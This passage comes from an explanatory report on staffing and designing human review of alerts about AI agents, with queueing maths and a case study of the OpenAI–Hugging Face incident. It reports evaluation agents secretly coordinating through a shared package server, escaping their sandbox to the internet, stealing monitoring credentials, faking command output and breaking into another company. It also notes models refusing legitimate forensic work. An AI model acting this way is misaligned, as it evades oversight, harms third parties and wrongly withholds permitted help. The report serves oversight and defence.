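An agent that tries the same forbidden command 60 times should produce one alert with a count of 60. If a faulty update makes 30 agents try the command, the reviewer needs one alert that lists all 30 runs. Grouping alerts interrupts the reviewer less often and keeps all the evidence available, so it is safer than raising the monitor's threshold.

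Grouping alerts can hide a second fault. Suppose the bank's agent triggers a string of alerts about mismatched addresses, and an analyst judges them harmless. Twenty minutes later the same agent emails a client's passport scan to an unknown recipient. If the software adds this to the existing group as alert number 14, nobody may open it. The software should therefore alert the group's owner again whenever the agent uses a new kind of tool, reaches a new system or does something with more serious consequences, even if the owner has already closed the group.

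Grouping alerts by cause is riskier than grouping them by run, because the software has to guess the cause. Two agents that delete files on the same night may share a bad instruction, or one may have a bad instruction while the other is following text that an attacker planted. The reviewer should be able to see why the software grouped the runs and to split them.

### Ranking by possible harm

Industrial plants typically aim for about 80% low-priority alarms, 15% medium and 5% high. The IChemE Safety Centre suggests that a much larger share of high-priority alarms means either that the plant is grossly unsafe or that someone has assigned the priorities badly.

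The hospital in San Francisco had this kind of priority problem. It had changed the alert for one type of abnormal rhythm from the manufacturer's default, a silent message, to an audible warning, which sounded 4,361 times in the month. About 95% of those alarms were false, and even the true ones called for no treatment, so a silent message would have been enough. Alarms for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart stops pumping blood, were false only 32% of the time. The hospital did give these a more urgent sound, with continual beeping instead of two beeps.

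For agents, a simple ranking multiplies two estimates:

priority = chance that the alert is real × damage a person could still prevent

An alert's score is the probability of the harm multiplied by its cost. A 2% chance that an agent is about to delete a live database, which would cost $500,000, scores $10,000. A 60% chance of a $2,000 error in a report scores $1,200. The deletion alert therefore ranks first, even though it is probably a false alarm. Ranking by the monitor's confidence alone would put the report first.

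The estimate of damage is the weak point in ranking alerts, because an agent's first suspicious action may look trivial. Slow failures also tend to rank low, and a busy team never gets to them. A team can counter this by reading a few low-ranked alerts every day and raising an alert's rank as it gets older. Priorities also drift upward, because a manager who wants attention for a particular system has an incentive to label its alerts "high". Someone has to check periodically what share of alerts is at each priority.

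### Showing the decisive step

Analysts told Alahmadi and colleagues that they lose respect for tools that don't give a reason for an alarm. A commercial product might supply only one generic sentence, and its detection logic might be secret, so analysts have to search the raw data for the reason. They thought more highly of rules they had written themselves for the organisation they were protecting.

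A reviewer who knows the context can settle a case in seconds. One company's security software warned of an attack on its database every time it sold a certain table, because the product's name contained the words "drop table", which is also a command for deleting data. Another team was puzzled by a lack of network traffic on a Friday until they realized that Friday wasn't a working day for the customer. A third investigated large transfers to another company before learning that the customer had just bought it.

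An alert about an agent should quote the exact command or message that triggered it. Alongside the quote, it should show the user's request, the agent's permissions at the time, and whatever the agent read just before acting. What the agent read matters most when an attacker has planted instructions in a web page. The alert should also explain what the action did, since "ran setup.py" is as unhelpful in an alert as in an approval prompt. *Alarm handling*, a human factors briefing from HPOG, suggests asking operators whether an alarm's cause, wording and required action are often unclear. Reviewers of agent alerts can answer the same questions.

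A short extract can mislead if it leaves out important evidence. In eight of the 51 false alarms for ventricular fibrillation, interference had spoiled the signal from every electrode but one. Often the monitor was not displaying the clean signal, so a nurse who looked at the screen would have seen what looked like a real emergency. With agents, an extract can also be falsely reassuring, as with the green check marks that followed an agent's own mistaken account. The reviewer needs a link to the full trajectory, and the extract should quote the log instead of a model's summary of it.

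People also forget to give alerting systems the context they need. Bedside monitors handle patients with pacemakers better when staff switch on a special mode, but staff had done so for only a third of those patients. If users have to register a planned bulk deletion by hand, many won't. The system can get this information more reliably from the change calendar or the agent's instructions.

### Capping the rate per person

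An organisation should set its alert cap according to how long its own alerts take to read, with some time left over for a case that turns out to be serious. It shouldn't copy the process industry's rate of one alert every ten minutes. That rate produces 48 alerts in an eight-hour shift, and a reviewer who needs 15 minutes for each can finish 32 at most.

Plants limit the peak rate of alerts as well as the average, because 30 alerts in five minutes are much harder to handle than 30 spread over a day. Agents can easily cause such a burst, since hundreds of them may share one model or one set of instructions. When the number of alerts jumps, it is more useful to find what the affected agents have in common and pause them together than to work through the alerts one by one while the other agents keep running.

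The cap is also the easiest of these measures to abuse. A manager can meet it by raising the monitor's threshold, which discards alerts about real failures along with false alarms. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016) points out that meeting EEMUA 191 may mean cutting alarms to a tenth of their current number, and that companies struggle to do this while keeping operators aware of what the plant is doing. Alerts above the cap still need a response. Those about slow harm can go to a queue that someone reads the next day, and those about fast harm can pause the agent automatically. Managers also shouldn't judge reviewers by how many alerts they close. Some security teams use this measure, according to Alahmadi and colleagues, and it rewards the quick dismissals that the cap is supposed to prevent.

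### Reviewing suppressed alerts

In process plants, an operator can "shelve" a nuisance alarm, which hides it for a limited time. The time limit matters because people forget what they have switched off. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites research in which nurses ignored alarms or turned them off inappropriately.

Any rule that suppresses agent alerts should have an owner, a written reason and an expiry date. Before switching the rule on, the organisation can apply it to the previous month's alerts to see which ones it would have hidden. The IChemE Safety Centre recommends this kind of test for alarm changes in general. If the rule would have hidden a known failure, it is too broad. A rule that ignores all deletions between 2 and 3 a.m. is more likely to fail this test than one that ignores only the backup job's deletions in the backup folder.

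A random sample of suppressed alerts is worth reading because it can reveal a rule that hides many failures, but it will usually miss a single serious one. If a team reads 300 and finds no failures, up to about 1% of the rest could still be real failures, or 100 in 10,000. The team should therefore read every suppressed alert that involves payments, deletions of live data or outside recipients, and sample the others. A busy team will drop this review first because reviewers almost never find anything.

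### One alert rewritten

Suppose the bank's monitor sends this to a mailbox that the whole team shares:

> HIGH: Anomalous behaviour in agent run 48213. Rule DI-7. Score 0.87. Please review.

The team receives it once for every account the agent opens. Nobody in particular has to respond, and finding out what happened means opening the log and looking up the rule. A better version, again invented, would go to one person at 9:24:

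> The account-opening agent is accepting applicants whose documents don't match
>
> - For: the duty analyst. Goes to the shift lead at 9:29 if unopened.
> - Do now: revoke the agent's write access to the client database. Then freeze the four accounts listed below.
> - Deadline: 9:50, when the agent will open its tenth bad account at the current rate.
> - What happened: at 9:20 the passport read "Anna Keller" and the application "Anna Brandt". The agent recorded "probably married, proceed" and opened the account.
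> - Rule it broke: a person must review every difference in surname.
> - Also in this run: three earlier accounts with the same problem, opened from 9:05. No other kinds of alert.
> - Possible innocent explanation: the applicants may have changed their names. None of the four files contains a certificate.
> - Full record: run 48213

The analyst can check the central claim by comparing two names. The alert includes a line about an innocent explanation because a reviewer who sees only the case against the agent will either trust the monitor too much or, after a few false alarms, stop trusting it. "No other kinds of alert" means that the monitor detected no second fault, though it could have missed one.

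The new version takes longer to read and depends on the monitor quoting the right step. The bank could test whether it is better on past alerts with known outcomes, giving half of its analysts the old format and half the new, then comparing how many real failures each group recognises and how long they take. Speed alone would be a poor measure, as it was with the redesigned display for browsing agents.

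## Working out how many people are needed

Even a clear alert does no good while every analyst is busy with another one. How many analysts a desk needs depends first on its load, the amount of work that arrives in an hour:

load = alerts per hour × handling time in hours

If 12 alerts arrive an hour and each takes an analyst 15 minutes, including notes and follow-up, the load is 12 × 0.25 = 3 hours of work per hour. Three analysts could keep up only if they were never idle. But alerts arrive unevenly, so the analysts will sometimes be idle, and they can't make up that time when alerts come faster. With three analysts, the queue therefore tends to grow for as long as the desk is open.

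### How long an alert waits

In 1917 the Danish mathematician A. K. Erlang published a formula for how long telephone callers wait for a free line. It is now called Erlang C, and it works for alerts too. For a load of *a* and a team of *c* analysts, the chance that an alert has to wait is

*C* = *Q* / (1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + … + *a*ᶜ⁻¹/(*c* − 1)! + *Q*), where *Q* = (*a*ᶜ/*c*!) × *c*/(*c* − *a*)

and the average wait is

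mean wait = *C* × handling time / (*c* − *a*).

With four analysts, *Q* is 13.5 and the other terms add up to 13, so 13.5/26.5, or 51%, of alerts have to wait. The mean wait over all alerts is 0.51 × 15 minutes, or about 7.6 minutes.

| Analysts | Share of time busy | Mean wait | Alerts that wait more than 14 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | Grows without limit | Eventually nearly all |
| 4 | 75% | 7.6 minutes | 20% |
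| 5 | 60% | 1.8 minutes | 4% |
| 6 | 50% | 0.5 minutes | 0.6% |

The last column uses the bank's 14-minute limit on time in the queue, which applies if the first analyst can revoke the agent's access. With four analysts, one alert in five would wait longer than that, even though the average wait looks acceptable. A desk should therefore choose its staffing by the share of alerts that exceed the limit, rather than by the average wait.

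If the alerts double to 24 an hour, five analysts can finish only 20 of them, so the backlog grows by four an hour and reaches 32 by the end of an eight-hour shift. Eight analysts would bring the mean wait down to 2.7 minutes, and nine to about one minute. Twice the alerts therefore need fewer than twice the analysts, because in a larger team someone is more likely to be free. For the same reason, one shared desk of nine has a shorter mean wait than two separate desks of five, provided that every analyst can judge every kind of alert. This condition limits the use of shared desks when analysts need knowledge of the work to recognise a mistake.

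Erlang C assumes that alerts arrive independently at a steady average rate. It also assumes that handling times vary a lot, with many short cases and a few very long ones, that any free analyst takes the oldest alert, and that nobody abandons an alert. The first assumption is the most likely to fail with AI agents, and waits during a burst of related alerts are much longer than those in the table. If every alert took almost exactly 15 minutes, waits would be about half as long as those in the table. Putting urgent alerts first shortens their wait but lengthens the wait for the rest.

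The formula is therefore more reliable for showing that a team is too small than for predicting a specific waiting time. An organisation with a month of recorded alerts can check the result by simulating how different numbers of analysts would have handled those alerts as they actually arrived, including any bursts.

### From seats to people

A week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40 of them, so keeping one seat occupied around the clock takes 168/40 = 4.2 people. If leave, illness and training take up a fifth of their time, it takes 4.2/0.8 = 5.25. The desk with five seats needs about 26 people.

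Fewer people may be enough if nights are quiet. Suppose only two alerts an hour arrive between 8 p.m. and 8 a.m. The load is 0.5, so a single analyst would be idle half the time. Yet the mean wait would be 15 minutes, because any alert that arrives during a long case must wait until the analyst finishes it. A second analyst would cut the mean wait to one minute and let the first take a break. With five seats by day and two by night, the desk needs about 18 people instead of 26. The saving disappears if agents do their largest jobs overnight, as they may when staff leave them work to finish by morning.

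When an organisation has few alerts, the number of people it needs depends more on the hours it covers than on the workload. OpenAI and Anthropic each pass about 12 hours of cases to people every week. Covering those cases day and night would take five people, and whoever was on duty would be busy 7% of the time. Paging an employee at home is much cheaper, but one who needs 15 minutes to wake up and log in would be too late for the bank's alerts, which can wait only 14 minutes.

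Another option is to send the alerts to an existing security operations centre. About four in five of the centres in the SANS Institute's 2025 survey already worked around the clock. In *Symbiotic Human–AI Collaboration For Augmented Cybersecurity Operations*, Yaich, Balondrade and colleagues propose adding the supervision of agents to the 29 functions they identify in such centres. But they also found that most of the high-value functions already demand sustained attention, so if a centre takes on agents without more staff, the alerts may just wait there instead.

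Companies that run driverless vehicles need staff at night too, and several described their shifts to US Senator Edward Markey in early 2026. At the trucking company Aurora (2026), remote staff work 12-hour shifts, alternating between four days and three days a week. That averages 42 hours a week, so four people can cover one seat around the clock, before leave and training. Waymo, which runs robotaxis, gave examples of nine-hour shifts that overlap by an hour so that people can hand over open cases. If Waymo pays for all nine hours, a seat takes about 4.7 people before leave. Longer shifts need fewer handovers, but people tend to miss more the longer they watch.

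The calculation assumes that trained people stay. If a quarter of the team leaves each year and every replacement needs three months of training, the desk loses another 6% of its capacity, and staffing each seat takes about 5.6 people.

Burnout is one reason security analysts leave. Security vendors often repeat that 71% of analysts suffer from it, a figure from *Voice of the SOC Analyst*, a 2022 survey by Tines, which sells software for automating analysts' work. The 71% reported "some level" of burnout, which covers both people who feel slightly worn down and people about to resign. Because the survey included only analysts, it also can't show whether they are worse off than nurses or accountants. The figure gives a manager a reason to ask her staff how they are coping and to track how many leave, but it can't be used in a staffing formula.

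### How many agents one person can supervise

The queueing calculation needs to know how often alerts arrive. A manager who hasn't deployed the agents yet may not have that number, and is more likely to ask how many agents one person can look after. Robotics researchers have studied the same question about robots. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call the answer "fan-out" and calculate it from two times:

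fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

Neglect time is how long a robot keeps performing acceptably when its operator ignores it. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to get it going again. If a robot can work alone for 27 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of help, the operator can help nine others before it needs her again. She can therefore handle 10 such robots in total, and this number is called the fan-out.

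To measure neglect time, Olsen and Goodrich suggest putting a robot in a random place, giving it a random goal and timing how long it makes progress. They warn that a robot may be closing in on its target quickly while driving into a dead end. An AI agent can similarly complete one step after another based on a wrong assumption. Its neglect time then looks long only because nobody has noticed the failure.

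Greater autonomy doesn't always let an operator manage more robots. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that reasons for itself for long periods but takes its orders in formal logic. Writing the orders might take the operator so long that she can manage fewer robots than before. An AI agent that runs for a week but takes most of a day to review presents the same problem. Slowing a robot down also lengthens its neglect time but reduces its output, and capping an agent's actions per minute does the same.

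Interaction time is hard to observe because most of it is spent thinking. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood instead measure fan-out and how long the robots stay active, then use these to calculate the effort each interaction took. That effort grows with the number of robots, because someone with ten has to recall what each was doing before she can help it. A fan-out calculated from tests with one robot is therefore probably too high.

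The formula also assumes that the operator helps each robot the moment it needs her. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, correct this by adding the time a machine spends waiting:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

A machine may wait because the operator is busy with another one or hasn't noticed that it needs help. If the robot in the example waits six minutes on average, its fan-out drops from 10 to 27/9 + 1 = 4.

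Cummings and Mitchell tested the correction with a simulation in which one person supervised four military drones. Including the waits lowered the predicted capacity by up to 67%, and the largest part of the drop came from operators not noticing that a drone needed them. When the drones were so highly automated that operators dealt only with exceptions, capacity was still 36% lower than the formula without waiting predicted. This case is closer to the work of people who respond to alerts about agents, and it suggests that automating the routine work removes much of the queue but that operators still fail to notice when they are needed.

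Suppose the bank's agent works correctly for eight hours between failures and each failure takes 30 minutes to fix. With no waiting, one person could supervise 480/30 + 1 = 17 such agents. If the bank counts its 55-minute detection time as waiting, the figure is 480/85 + 1, or between six and seven. Cummings and Mitchell intend their formula as an upper limit, and for agents that limit can be too high because the formula treats waiting as lost performance, whereas an agent that fails unnoticed may be doing damage the whole time. The bank should use the lower of this number and the number its deadline allows.

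Cummings and Mitchell also cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. By that measure, four analysts at the desk with 12 alerts an hour are overworked, because they are busy 75% of the time, while five would be comfortable. The studies concerned people controlling vehicles, so 70% is only a starting point for an alert desk.

### What robotaxis can teach

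Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per assistant. At 5.25 people per seat, keeping 70 assistants on duty would take about 370 employees, although Waymo hasn't published the total.

The figure of 43 vehicles per assistant is only a rough guide to workload, because some of the 3,000 vehicles are parked or charging at any moment and the 70 assistants include specialists who handle collisions, the police and towing. In its letter to Senator Markey, Waymo withheld its own ratio as confidential. Its figure of 400,000 rides a week works out to about 34 rides per hour for each assistant on duty.

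A ratio of machines to people means little without knowing how often the machines ask for help and how long each request takes. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reports in *Remote Back Seat Operators* that all seven companies it questioned refused to disclose how often their vehicles ask for help. If each request took 30 seconds (an invented figure, as Waymo gives only "seconds"), an assistant covering 43 vehicles would be busy for 43 minutes of every hour if each vehicle asked twice an hour. If requests took five minutes, the assistant could handle only about nine in the same 43 minutes, from all the vehicles together.

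Waymo's assistants also don't watch the vehicles. A vehicle sends a request when it meets something ambiguous, such as an obstacle it might drive around, and an available assistant replies with information or a suggested path. The vehicle usually resolves the question before the answer arrives. Waymo designs its vehicles to pull over somewhere safe if the connection fails.

Some agents work in much the same way. If an agent stops before a payment and waits for approval, a slow answer only delays the work. The robotaxi ratio is a reasonable comparison for such agents once an organisation has measured how often they request help. But an agent that has misread its instructions usually has no reason to request help. The bank's agent recorded "probably married, proceed" and opened the account. A person learns of that only if a monitor flags it or someone reads the record, so the number of agents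 one person can oversee depends on the monitor's alerts as well as the agents' requests. If an organisation copied Waymo's ratio for agents that don't request help, it would be staffing for requests, which are easier to handle, and leaving out the work of checking alerts and records.

Even when a machine requests help, the person can give a wrong answer. Markey's office cites a US National Transportation Safety Board investigation of a Waymo vehicle that relied on incorrect information from an assistant and passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. The vehicle was supposed to be able to reject bad advice. One case can't establish an error rate, but it is a good reason to check the quality of people's answers as well as their speed. Waymo measures both, and suspends assistants' certification after a mistake until they have had more training.

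The most useful practice in the letters comes from Zoox, another robotaxi company, which says it tracks how busy its remote staff are in real time. When they have too much to do, it can call in more people, transfer work to another centre or make fewer robotaxis available. An organisation running agents could easily adopt the last of these. If alerts have been waiting more than ten minutes, it can delay new runs until the desk catches up. It loses some of the agents' output on a busy afternoon, but hiring and training another analyst would take months.

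### What reviewers do when the work outgrows them

People at an overloaded desk look at each item less carefully or stop looking at some of them, so the queue doesn't grow forever as it would in theory. The best recent evidence comes from code review, where a developer's colleagues read a proposed change, called a pull request, before it becomes part of the product.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of changes each completed. After ten months they had roughly done so. By then the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so the load per reviewer had doubled.

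| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a human-written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests was also growing. If the earlier shares also hold for early 2025, the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, from 11 to 99 for every 100 original pull requests. The number of reviews with a comment rose by about two-thirds, so reviewers as a group did more careful work but still fell far behind. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month while approving twice as many without comment, which suggests that each person's capacity for careful review was fairly fixed.

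The decline in scrutiny affected everything in the queue, not just the AI's work. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, those the company had labelled as written by AI were as likely as the others to get a human review, and took about 20% longer to get from the first review to completion. Similarly, if a new group of agents sends a monitoring desk many trivial alerts, the analysts will probably also spend less time on alerts from older agents.

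Quality did not visibly suffer, as developers reversed about the same share of changes as before and AI-written changes were no more likely to need a quick repair. Many of the skipped reviews may therefore have added little, or the automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch. But He and colleagues caution that these measures do not capture defects that surface later, outages, or code that becomes hard to maintain. The company was also unusually keen on AI and did not limit spending on it. The study provides strong evidence that people paid less attention to the changes, but its evidence about what they missed is weak.

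This company chose to route work around its reviewers even though a pull request can wait a week without harming anyone. A harmful agent run continues while an alert waits, so monitoring staff under the same pressure have less time and are more tempted to dismiss alerts quickly.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI research code on GitHub. About 80% of changes without signs of AI use had a formal review by someone other than the author, the same share as in early 2024. For people who run fleets of agents, the rate was below 30%, down from about 50% before they had agents. More than half of the gap between this group and the 80% rate therefore existed before the agents, perhaps because very productive developers have always been harder to keep up with.

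*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that some developers regard human review as the bottleneck that keeps AI from making software development more productive, while others want people to remain accountable at every step. The software company StrongDM takes the first view to its conclusion by instructing its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

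He and his colleagues recommend a less absolute approach: decide in advance which changes may go through without human review, and set targets for the number and thoroughness of reviews. This is good advice for a monitoring desk too, because when there are more alerts than people can read, some will go unread. A manager who chooses those alerts beforehand can make sure they concern draft reports, whereas a tired analyst choosing at 4 a.m. may skip alerts about payments.

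### Letting AI speed up triage

Shorter handling times reduce the workload just as fewer alerts would, and AI assistants could shorten them by summarising alerts and gathering the evidence. In a randomised trial that Microsoft published in 2024, experienced security staff who used its Security Copilot assistant worked 22% faster and were 7% more accurate than those without it.

If that means 22% less time per alert, handling time at the example desk falls from 15 minutes to 11.7 and the load from 3 to 2.3. Four analysts could then keep the mean wait to about 1.9 minutes, nearly as short as with five analysts and no assistant. Staffing one fewer seat around the clock saves about five people. Because that saving is large and Microsoft sells the assistant, a buyer should first measure the time saved on its own alerts. Working out whether an agent did what its user wanted is a different task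 from reading a security alert, and it may leave less for an assistant to look up.

An average over many tasks can also hide what happens when the assistant is wrong. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate mammograms after seeing a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Even the most experienced dropped from about 82% to 45%.

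Security analysts may be more sceptical than these radiologists, and they can usually check a log for themselves. But the danger is greatest for the most important alerts. An assistant with the same blind spots as the agent may give a persuasive summary to an analyst who has two minutes to decide, which would undo part of the benefit of having a person review the alert.

A desk can test for this by planting known failures among its alerts, some with misleading summaries, and counting how many of these failures analysts dismiss. For the most serious alerts, analysts could also record their own judgement before seeing the assistant's, though this would give up the time saved on those alerts. If one alert in ten at the example desk were serious and took the full 15 minutes, the average handling time would rise from 11.7 minutes to about 12, which four analysts could still manage.

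### What the EU will require

The EU's AI Act puts some of these staffing decisions into law, though only for "high-risk" systems, such as AI that assesses people's creditworthiness or screens job applicants. Most coding agents fall outside that category.

Article 14 requires developers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Developers must also help those people stay aware of the tendency to rely on the output too much. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system poses a serious risk.

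The Act sets a minimum number of people only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although some police and border uses are exempt. For everything else, an organisation has to work out how many people effective oversight takes, and a regulator could reasonably ask to see the calculation.

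These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. An amending law that took effect in July postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, including credit and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

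## From an alert to a stopped agent

A monitoring team with enough analysts can open every alert on time and still leave the agent running. OpenAI's staff noticed signs of the same problem three times in the early summer of 2026, but its agents still broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, on 11 July.

The agents that broke in were working on ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI runs such tests with some safeguards off, to see the most a model can do. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without the internet, but they all got software packages from one shared internal service, Artifactory. During training runs in May, other agents had begun leaving notes for one another on Artifactory and found a way to reach the internet through it.

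### What people noticed and when

OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives the dates and times below, in UTC. All three alerts came at a weekend.

| Date | What people or tools noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| About Tuesday 26 May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | Nothing that it describes |
| Saturday 27 June | A security tool flagged a scan of the internal network | Traced the scan to an ExploitGym run; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
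| Sunday 5 July | An alert followed an outage of Artifactory, which the agents had overloaded | Rebuilt Artifactory and resumed evaluations on 7 July |
| Sunday 19 July, 12:03 | A security tool flagged unusual use of Artifactory's accounts | Began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37 |
| Monday 20 July | Staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | Contacted Hugging Face and made the link |

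Agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 on Saturday 11 July. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The delays follow by subtraction:

- From the sighting in late May to the first stopped run: about 54 days
- From the alert of 27 June to the break-in: 14 days
- From the alert of 5 July to the break-in: just over 5 days
- From the break-in to OpenAI's next alert: 8 days and 7 hours
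- From Hugging Face's disclosure to the link: 4 days
- From the alert of 19 July to the first stopped run: 5 hours and 34 minutes

OpenAI was slow to act on the forbidden communication and slow to notice the break-in. Agents posted the first message on 12 May. People noticed the communication two weeks later, but took almost eight more weeks to stop the agents. OpenAI took nine days to notice the break-in, and by then it had already begun stopping the runs for another reason.

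### The alert that staff could explain

The staff who investigated on 27 June worked out that agents in an ExploitGym run were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network. On-call staff then advised against stopping the run, and OpenAI doesn't say why. One plausible reason is that a hacking test is supposed to look like hacking, so the alert may have seemed like what analysts call a benign trigger. But the agents were scanning OpenAI's own network, and they had gained administrator rights over Artifactory the evening before.

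Stopping that run might have prevented the outage a week later. It would not by itself have prevented the break-in, which came from runs that started after the evaluations resumed. The decision to resume therefore mattered more. OpenAI had closed the weaknesses it knew about, and the rebuild had wiped the message board. But agents were back on the internet by 00:06 on 8 July, within about a day of the restart, and had a new board that afternoon.

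*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk by OpenAI, reports that the company began training a new, "highly persistent" model on 11 June, and that this model could read what earlier ones had left in Artifactory. If OpenAI had closed the board in the 16 days between the sighting in May and the start of that training, the model that led the attack might not have learned to look for one. But it might have learned anyway, because OpenAI later found agents improvising other channels during training.

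The best-known case of people seeing an alert and not acting on it is the breach of the American retailer Target in late 2013. *Missed Alarms and 40 Million Stolen Credit Card Numbers* (Riley, Elgin and colleagues, 2014), published in Bloomberg Businessweek, reported that monitoring staff in Bangalore received a warning about malicious software and passed it to the security team in Minneapolis, which did nothing. The monitoring tool could have deleted the software automatically, but Target had turned that function off. Target removed the software about two weeks later, after federal investigators contacted the company.

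Target said its team had looked at the activity and decided it did not need immediate follow-up. By that account, Target's staff and OpenAI's each read a true alert and underestimated it. More analysts would have helped only if one of them had judged the alert differently.

### Hugging Face's weekend

Hugging Face uses software with a language model to sort security signals. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), correlating those signals revealed the break-in. The disclosure does not state when the first signal appeared or when a person first looked at it. *The agent was cheating on a test*, a review by the security company Anzenna of which controls held, lists the alert as "Correlated correctly, never paged".

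According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the agents were inside for about two and a half days. The daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) show that 11,569 of their 17,613 actions, about two-thirds, happened on the Saturday and Sunday.

Agents ran their first command on a Hugging Face server at 16:07 on Saturday, and within 13 hours they had administrator-level access to several groups of servers. Someone paged that evening would have had a few hours to cut the agents off before the worst of the intrusion. Staff who first saw the alert on Monday morning would have been more than a day too late. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a severe signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week.

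Its staff also lost time when they turned to AI models for help analysing more than 17,000 recorded events. The commercial models they tried first refused, because the providers' safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff switched to a model they could run on their own machines, which completed the analysis in hours rather than the usual days. A company that expects to investigate this way should take the easy precaution of testing its model on real attack logs beforehand.

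On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later OpenAI wrote again about credentials it had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack. Hugging Face also reported that the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server had turned up in its investigation. If Hugging Face had found that name by the 17th and mentioned it, the two companies might have made the link three days sooner.

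### What the independent investigators could see

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they report that roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 joined the attack. The agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files in just over five days, or around 500 messages an hour excluding the files.

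Checking a small random sample of the agents would probably have shown that something was wrong. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them. If there were 20,000, 6% used the board, and someone who checked 50 at random would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one that did. If there were 50,000, the chance would have been about 70%.

Many runs were millions of tokens (word fragments) long. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, which would take a person 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. OpenAI later used a simple text search for the board's location in Artifactory to find nearly all the runs that had used the board. To do the same search during the attack, staff would have had to know that the board existed and roughly where it was.

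The attack also faded before anyone at OpenAI noticed it. A large share of the agents' runs ended at the same moment early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues don't know why. Someone looking only at a graph of activity could easily have mistaken the drop for a successful intervention.

The investigation provides good evidence about the agents but little about OpenAI's staff. It did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how the company investigated or what it planned to change, so OpenAI is the only source for who noticed what. The researchers had nearly all the relevant runs, though many were missing small parts. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from what they published. The researchers say they disclosed every important removal in the text, but admit that they made some judgement calls partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

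They had far too much material to read by hand, so they left most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model made errors that they did not catch for some time, and it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about.

Agents had also faked the output of commands in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 runs. The fakes that Wijk and colleagues found were small tests and easy to spot. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the faked output unless OpenAI means different logs. Anyone judging an alert quickly should therefore compare the agent's record with one the agent can't alter, such as a log of network traffic kept elsewhere.

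### Five and a half hours on 19 July

The delay on 19 July is the easiest to study because OpenAI published what the agents did during it. The alert came at 12:03. By 14:43 agents had stolen credentials and used them to read 956 stored secrets, including some belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. At 15:59 they took full control of the machine beneath Artifactory, and at 16:48 they created an administrator account for themselves. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37.

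OpenAI doesn't say when a person first opened the alert, so it may have sat unopened for some of those hours and been under investigation for the rest. A pause while staff investigated would have prevented more than a faster investigation could. The theft of the monitoring tool's credentials also shows why the controls for stopping agents should be outside any system the agents can reach.

After the runs were stopped, OpenAI still had to block new ExploitGym runs, which it did completely only on 20 July. Responders also removed 22 administrator accounts that day that the agents had made. Some of the damage on 19 July came from agents that were running a different model and had found keys left behind by earlier agents. On 23 July, OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving the family of models behind the attack. It then found one more version still in light use and shut it down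 on 29 July.

An organisation that practises stopping an agent should therefore time each step: ending the run, preventing new ones, revoking every credential the agent used or created, and finding other places where the same model is at work. Ending the run may take minutes, but OpenAI took ten days to find the other places where the same model was at work.

### OpenAI's new rules

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the incident. It now requires automated monitoring of the model's reasoning during all training and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Together with the technical report, it sets out what should happen after a flag:

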